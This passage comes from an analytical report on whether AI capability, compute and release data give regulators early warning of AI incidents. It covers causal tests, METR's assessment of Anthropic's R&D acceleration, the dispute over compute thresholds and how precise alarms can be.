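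The method assumes that the developers' incidents would have grown at the same rate without the release, and that one developer's release does not affect another's incidents. The second assumption fails when customers switch developers. Suppose that without a release, incidents would have risen from 20 to 30 at developer A and from 10 to 15 at developer B. A then releases a model that attracts some of B's users, which moves two incidents from B to A but causes no new ones. Incidents now rise to 32 at A, a 60% increase, and to 13 at B, a 30% increase. Comparing the two growth rates (1.6/1.3) gives the incorrect result that the new model raised A's incidents by 23%.

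A developer's own marketing and launch dates also remain as common drivers because they affect only that developer. Comparing upgrades with launches that set no record is a better check for these drivers.

The number of developers limits the evidence more than the number of incidents does. If five developers are otherwise alike and one releases a model, that developer has a 20% chance of showing the largest rise in incidents by luck. The chance that the releasing developer does so by luck in each of three separate quarters is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

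### The gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Capability and wide use usually arrive on the same day. They came apart in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9. For about two months, the capability existed but few people could use it. The explanations predict different incidents for that period:

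| Explanation | April to early June | After June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities cause harm once the public has them | No change | More incidents that depend on those abilities |
| New abilities cause harm even in few hands | More incidents at Anthropic and the organizations with access | A further rise |
| A launch brings in users | No change | More incidents of every kind with Anthropic's products |
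| Publicity raises reporting | More reports of many kinds, including old incidents | Another rise if the launch makes headlines |
| Funding drives both series | No sudden change | No sudden change |

The total number of incidents cannot distinguish between all of these explanations. A rise only after June 9 would fit both new abilities and new users, so the analyst would have to check whether the extra incidents required abilities that earlier models lacked. This check is harder because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A quarterly VAR would miss the gap between the two dates because both fall in the second quarter.

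The incident counts are also small. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. If 28% of them took place in those months, as in the earlier sample of 100, the database had about 14 incidents a month from that period. At that rate, two months would bring 28 incidents, and the next two months would need about 45 for the difference to be significant. If incidents cluster enough to triple the variance, they would need about 60. Late reports will also change the counts, especially if companies disclose more of their own past incidents.

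Even a clear rise would be only one case, and other companies released models and made headlines in the same months. Several such gaps would be much stronger evidence. If each rise had a 50% chance of fitting an explanation by coincidence, five in a row would fit about 3% of the time.

### Evidence from inside a company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company's own data to examine a related question, whether AI is speeding up AI research there. The problem is similar to a common driver, because faster progress could come from AI assistance, more computing power or other changes at the company.

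Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models for its work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report.

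The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, whose website charts AI progress, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

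*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR could test this driver much better than outsiders can, because it could use the company's own compute figures instead of estimates. Its finding about AI assistance is weaker. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Ruling out faster compute growth does not show how much each remaining factor contributed. Globaia cites writers who point out that a one-time jump fits the data as well as self-reinforcing progress does.

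Readers cannot check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment concerns what drives capability, but a developer's records could also help identify what drives incidents. They would show how many people used each model, which version was behind a failure and when the developer changed its detection rules. An evaluator could then compare failures per million uses before and after an upgrade under the same detection rules.

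A developer could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Funding, publicity and the season would be the same for both halves, so a difference in incidents beyond chance would come from the new model. If each half had 10 million users and one user in 100,000 normally came to harm each month, the half with the old model would have about 100 incidents a month. A rate about 30% higher in the other half would be statistically significant. The experiment would miss harm to people who are not users, such as a parent who gets a scam call in a cloned voice.

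## Deciding whether a lead is good enough for early warning

A regulator may have to decide whether to use a lead long before anyone knows what causes it, since 40 quarters of data cannot rule out a common driver. If the regulator uses the lead only to decide when to prepare, the cause matters less than whether the warnings are reliable and early enough.

### The case for an indicator that causes nothing

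A signal can warn of an event without causing it, as a barometer does with a storm. Economists have long used such signals. Stock and Watson recount in *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003) that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns included the Dow Jones index of share prices in their first list of leading indicators in 1938.

An indicator can be more useful than the driver behind it. Funding may affect both capability and incidents, but much private investment is hard to observe, while capability scores sometimes appear within days of a release. In the earlier example with a hidden driver, adding past capability to the forecast cut the typical error by 40%, although capability had no effect on incidents. A regulator who used those forecasts to decide when to hire more investigators would benefit as much as if capability were the cause.

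This is a good argument for preparing, but someone who doesn't know why an indicator works can't easily tell when it will stop working. For example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm, but it also falls when a hiker carries it up a mountain. A hiker who doesn't know that it measures air pressure wouldn't know to allow for the altitude, and would wrongly expect a storm.

### When the lead can be trusted

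The driver's links to both series have to stay stable. In the earlier example, funding affected capability after one quarter and incidents after three. Suppose developers start bringing products to market faster, so that funding now affects incidents after one quarter too. Capability from two quarters ago then has no relation to incidents, but the regulator's old equation still multiplies it by 0.8. The variance of the forecast errors is 1.25 + 0.8² × 1.25 = 2.05. The regulator would do better to ignore the indicator and predict the average every quarter, which would give a variance of 1.25.

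Economists have seen such a change in the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The spread was one of the best predictors of American output in older data, but Stock and Watson cite several studies in which it became less useful after 1985. One explanation for its success is that tighter monetary policy raises short-term rates and slows the economy. If so, a change in how the central bank sets policy can change what the spread predicts.

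A lead is also less useful for early warning if people change the indicator because of the alarm. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Hooker (2024) applies this to training compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. If a high capability score brings inspections, a developer might delay publishing its scores or withhold its best model from testing. The score would then fall without any change in the products people use.

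Responses to an alarm can make it look better or worse than it is. A public alarm may lead journalists and companies to search for incidents, which raises the count and seems to confirm the warning. If the regulator's preparations prevent harm, a correct alarm looks false. To limit both problems, the regulator can keep the definition of an incident fixed, count incidents found through extra searches separately, and record what it did after each alarm.

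### Why acting on the indicator may not help

Suppose funding drives both training compute and the number of users, and training compute has no effect on incidents. If a regulator caps training compute, developers may instead spend the money on advertising or on chips that run existing models for more people. Incidents could then rise faster than before, and training compute would no longer give the regulator early warning of them.

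A cap on compute might still reduce incidents if compute affects them as well as sharing a driver with them. But the size of the lead does not show how much of it is causal, so a regulator cannot use it to calculate how many incidents a cap would prevent. That calculation requires the kind of evidence described in the previous section, such as comparisons between developers or a staggered release.

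### The dispute over training compute

Some governments already use training compute as a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Cost also rises with compute. They put the computing cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, so a high threshold spares small companies.

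They concede that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. If each of these three relations were linear with a correlation of magnitude 0.8, and nothing else linked the four variables, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only 26% of the variation in risk.

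Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using the threshold to select models for closer examination, then using evaluations of what those models can do to choose their safeguards. More generally, a crude measure should trigger light requirements that regulators can later withdraw, and a more precise measure can justify more burdensome ones.

Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the rules do not clearly specify how to count FLOP.

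The comparison with BLOOM is weaker evidence than it seems, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 4.5% of BLOOM's parameters uses as much compute if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. But Hooker's broader point, that better data and methods give more capability for the same compute, doesn't depend on this example. Heim and Koessler accept that point, but they expect the change to be gradual and think regulators can update the thresholds.

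Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Hooker mainly criticizes compute as a measure of risk, while Heim and Koessler defend it as an easy way to choose which models to inspect. A measure can be good enough for choosing models even if it estimates risk poorly.

Developments since 2024 have supported Hooker's position. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers now spend so much compute on reinforcement learning that it is no longer safe to assume later training adds so little. Counting both kinds of compute doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training models to reason can produce far more capability per FLOP than pretraining, so the sum may become a steadily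 worse proxy for capability.

Developers can also get better results from a trained model by using more compute each time it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. A law could also count this compute, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. The same paper notes that the gains eventually level off, so extra compute cannot turn every old model into a leading one.

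Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Hooker's alternative is a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. The moving threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it could not warn of a surge in incidents, because it would flag the same share of models each year whether or not incidents were rising.

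Ansari argued in September 2026 that compute thresholds remain useful for selecting models to examine but are not enough to regulate what happens after training. None of the three regimes Ansari compares (the EU's, the revoked American order and a voluntary British code) imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model.

The dispute matters for early warning mainly because it concerns whether the link is stable. Compute can be a reasonable way to pick out risky models in a given year even if its growth doesn't predict when incidents will rise. A lead estimated from years when capability came mostly from pretraining would probably be unreliable now.

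### Forecasting data the model has not seen

A lead should first have to improve forecasts out of sample. Stock and Watson describe the usual procedure. To forecast the first quarter of 1990, the analyst estimates the equation with data up to the end of 1989, makes the forecast, then moves forward one quarter and repeats the process. The analyst must also choose the number of lags and the form of the model without using later data. The result is

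relative error = mean squared error with the indicator / mean squared error of a rival without it

A value below 1 means that the indicator helped.

The advertising study by Ashley and colleagues shows that adding a leading series can improve a model's fit but worsen its forecasts. Of their 80 quarters of data, they used the 60 from 1956 to 1970 to fit their models and kept the last 20 for testing. In one preliminary model, adding past advertising reduced the error variance for consumption by 13% in the years used for fitting, but in the test years the mean squared error was 11% higher than without advertising. An analyst who tries many lags and model forms can easily pick one that fits chance patterns in the sample.

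Twenty quarters is a small sample for such a test. In the opposite direction, past consumption cut the mean squared error of advertising forecasts by 26%, but this was significant only at about the 9% level. Ashley and colleagues wrote that they would split the data more evenly if they repeated the study. With 38 quarters of AI data, an even split would leave 19 to estimate the equation and 19 to test it, so the test would detect only a large improvement.

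### Using only what forecasters knew

An out-of-sample test can still overstate how useful a lead is if it uses revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, studied a US index that combines indicators such as building permits, new orders and share prices. They repeated earlier tests of the index using the data that forecasters had at the time. The index considerably improved forecasts of industrial production when tested on revised data, but the improvement disappeared with real-time data, and a model that used only past production was often the best.

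Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, ran a similar test for 1989 to 2009 and, in contrast, found that the index reduced the mean squared error for industrial production by 10 to 15%, even in real time. But it did not improve forecasts of a broader index of current economic activity, although an earlier study had reported an improvement. Heij and colleagues think the earlier result may have come from using figures that were not yet available on the forecast date.

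The revisions can be large. Heij and colleagues show that statisticians first put the annualized growth of American industrial production in the second half of 2007 at 0.8% and later at 2.2%. AI capability scores and incident counts also change after publication. The Epoch Capabilities Index has existed only since 2025, so a real-time test could cover only a handful of quarters so far.

### Beating a simple trend

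When incidents are growing, a capability indicator has to predict them better than a simple extension of the trend, because a weaker baseline can make a poor indicator look good. Suppose incidents grow by 12% a quarter, from 100 to 112, 125, 140 and then 157. Using the average of the first four quarters to forecast the fifth would give 119, which is 38 too low. A capability model that predicted 142 would seem much better, since it would be only 15 too low. But adding 12% to the fourth quarter's figure would have been almost exactly right.

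Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) made a forecast of this kind at a hackathon. They fitted a Poisson regression to the AIID's yearly totals and allowed for faster growth from 2021. The model uses no data on capability or compute. It predicts 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, or growth of 43 to 62% a year for five years. Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, which is within that range.

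Elbashir and colleagues tested their model by training it on earlier years, forecasting 2022 to 2024, and comparing the results with a forecast that extended the recent average. The model did not win every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is limited support, because there are only three yearly values and an average is easy to beat when incidents are growing. They also used the errors from these backtests to adjust how fast forecast incidents can grow and how wide the forecast ranges are, so the backtests are not an independent check on the final forecast.

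Their estimate for 2025 shows how much real-time data can matter. They had only part of the year's incidents, scaled them up to allow for late entries, and got 215. Stanford HAI later counted 362. The two counts may not cover exactly the same incidents, but a forecaster relying on the estimate would have seen a slight fall from 233 incidents in 2024, although the number actually rose by more than half.

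A trend is the right baseline for a capability-based forecast because it is easy to compute and needs no theory about what drives incidents. But a trend cannot predict a change in growth, so a leading indicator could be useful there. An analyst should compare the two separately for quarters when incidents surged, as well as over the whole test period, because an indicator could have a slightly larger average error than the trend and still be better at warning of surges.

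### The record in economics

Stock and Watson tested up to 43 economic series in each of seven countries, with data from 1959 to 1999. In Granger tests, 40% of the relationships they examined helped predict inflation and 44% helped predict output. But at a two-quarter horizon, only 9% of the series beat a forecast based on past inflation alone in both 1971–84 and 1985–99, and only 12% beat the equivalent forecast for output in both periods.

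Those percentages are about what would be expected by chance. For inflation, 31% of the series beat the simple forecast in the earlier period and 30% in the later one. If success in the two periods were unrelated, about 9% (0.31 × 0.30) would succeed in both. A series that beat the forecast in the earlier period was no more likely to beat it in the later one than a series picked at random. A significant Granger test did not improve the odds either.

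Small samples were probably only part of the cause. When Stock and Watson simulated data in which the relationships never changed, performance typically differed between the two periods by only about a third as much as in the real data. Rossi (2021), in a later review, also treats instability as a widespread problem in economic forecasting. There is little reason to expect AI to be more stable, because its products and the way people use them change faster than most of the economies in these studies.

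Stock and Watson got better results by making a separate forecast from each indicator and taking the median, which avoided the worst of the instability. An analyst of AI could do the same with a capability index, time horizons, compute and pretraining loss instead of choosing whichever predicted best in the past. The median protects against one indicator failing, but it would help much less if all four depend on the same driver and that driver's link to incidents changes.

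### How often an alarm would be right

A regulator needs a yes-or-no signal more than a relative error. Suppose a surge is a quarter in which incidents exceed the trend by an agreed margin, and that this happens in 20% of quarters. The alarm flags 70% of surges in advance, but it also goes off before 30% of the other quarters. In 100 quarters:

| | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14 | 24 | 38 |
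| No alarm | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only 14 of the 38 alarms, or 37%, come before a surge. The alarms catch 70% of surges, but most are false because calm quarters are four times as common as surges. They are still informative, because the chance of a surge rises from 20% to 37% after an alarm and falls to about 10% without one.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining surges. If the alarm caught every surge but went off before 30% of calm quarters, 45% of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70% of surges but went off before 10% of calm quarters, 64% would be right. Rare surges are much harder to predict reliably. If they came in only 5% of quarters, about 11% of alarms would be right at the original rates.

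Whether 37% is good enough depends on how much a response saves relative to its cost. The regulator would respond to 38 alarms to be ready for 14 surges, so a response has to save more than 38/14, or 2.7, times its cost when a surge comes. The 62 quarters without an alarm include 6 surges, so if a response saves more than 62/6, or 10.3, times its cost, the regulator should respond every quarter. The alarm is therefore useful only for responses that save between 2.7 and 10.3 times their cost.

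Nobody could know the rates this precisely, because a series of 38 quarters would contain only seven or eight surges. If an alarm caught five of seven, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 29% to 96%.

### How much warning is left

A lead of two quarters gives much less than six months' notice. Suppose capability in January to March predicts incidents in July to September. The first period ends three months before the second begins. If the capability figures come out in mid-May, the regulator has less than seven weeks before a surge in incidents could begin. If checking the data and agreeing on a response took a month, two or three weeks would remain.

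Some indicators would be published too late for early warning. For example, a surge two quarters after the February 2026 bend would have ended by the time OpenAI published its pretraining losses. The forecast also uses past incidents, and reporting delays make the latest counts incomplete. The regulator would have to estimate the latest quarters' counts or leave them out, and the tests of the alarm should do the same.

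Monthly data could save some time, since the regulator would not have to wait for the quarter to end. The regulator could save more time if developers agreed to share capability results before release, because the warning could then start from the test date instead of the publication date. To test the alarm, the regulator would then need a record of such private results, which no public series can provide.

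### What an alarm could justify

Existing rules for escalating AI incidents mostly begin with an incident that has already happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for international coordination, a milder alert in which countries share information or support, or no international response. Of the ten cases tested, five called for coordination, two for an alert, and three for neither.

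A statistical alarm could not meet even the first of these criteria, that AI helped cause the incident, because the alarm concerns incidents that may never occur. The milder alert is the closest match, since sharing information takes little effort and does not require anyone to have been harmed.

Gomez and colleagues also propose a trigger that suits time series better. For AI harms that occur constantly at a low level, the trigger would be an abnormal change in their rate, severity or distribution. Banks treat fraud similarly, expecting some losses and escalating only when these exceed an agreed tolerance. The AI trigger would require companies to use the same categories of harm, which they do not yet do.

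The regulator could combine the two signals by monitoring more closely after a capability-based alarm and responding more strongly only if early reports then exceeded the tolerance. Suppose early reports exceed it in 60% of surges and 10% of calm quarters, whether or not there was an alarm. Of the 38 alarms in the table, about 8.4 true alarms and 2.4 false ones would pass this check, so 78% of the stronger responses would be to real surges. However, the confirmation would come only after the surge had begun.

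Heim and Koessler's principle for compute thresholds applies here too. An alarm that is right 37% of the time could justify cheap steps that are easy to reverse:

- reviewing new incident reports every week instead of every month;
- asking developers for recent figures on failures and usage;
- moving staff to the types of harm that the forecast concerns;
- preparing guidance, for example for banks that expect more voice fraud.

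It could not by itself justify expensive measures such as stopping a release or capping compute.

More monitoring can also mean more alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that a large volume of alerts burdens the people who have to check them. They also note that AI, unlike other high-risk fields, has no widely used system for reporting near misses. An alarm would be a good reason to collect near misses for a few months, as long as the regulator keeps them out of the incident series used to judge the alarm.

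Even a correctly predicted surge might not trigger any legal duty. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law treats each incident separately and, for the most serious harms, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Thousands of small frauds could each fall below these thresholds. EU financial rules instead require companies to add up computer failures that have the same cause. If AI rules did the same, investigators could use an alarm to decide when to start looking for such clusters.

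The regulator should also decide in advance when to abandon the alarm. If 37% of alarms are correct, the chance of eight false alarms in a row is only about 2.5%, so such a run is a strong reason to stop using it. But at 38 alarms per 100 quarters, eight alarms take more than five years. A broken indicator could stay in use that long unless the regulator also watches for changes in products, reporting and the size of forecast errors.
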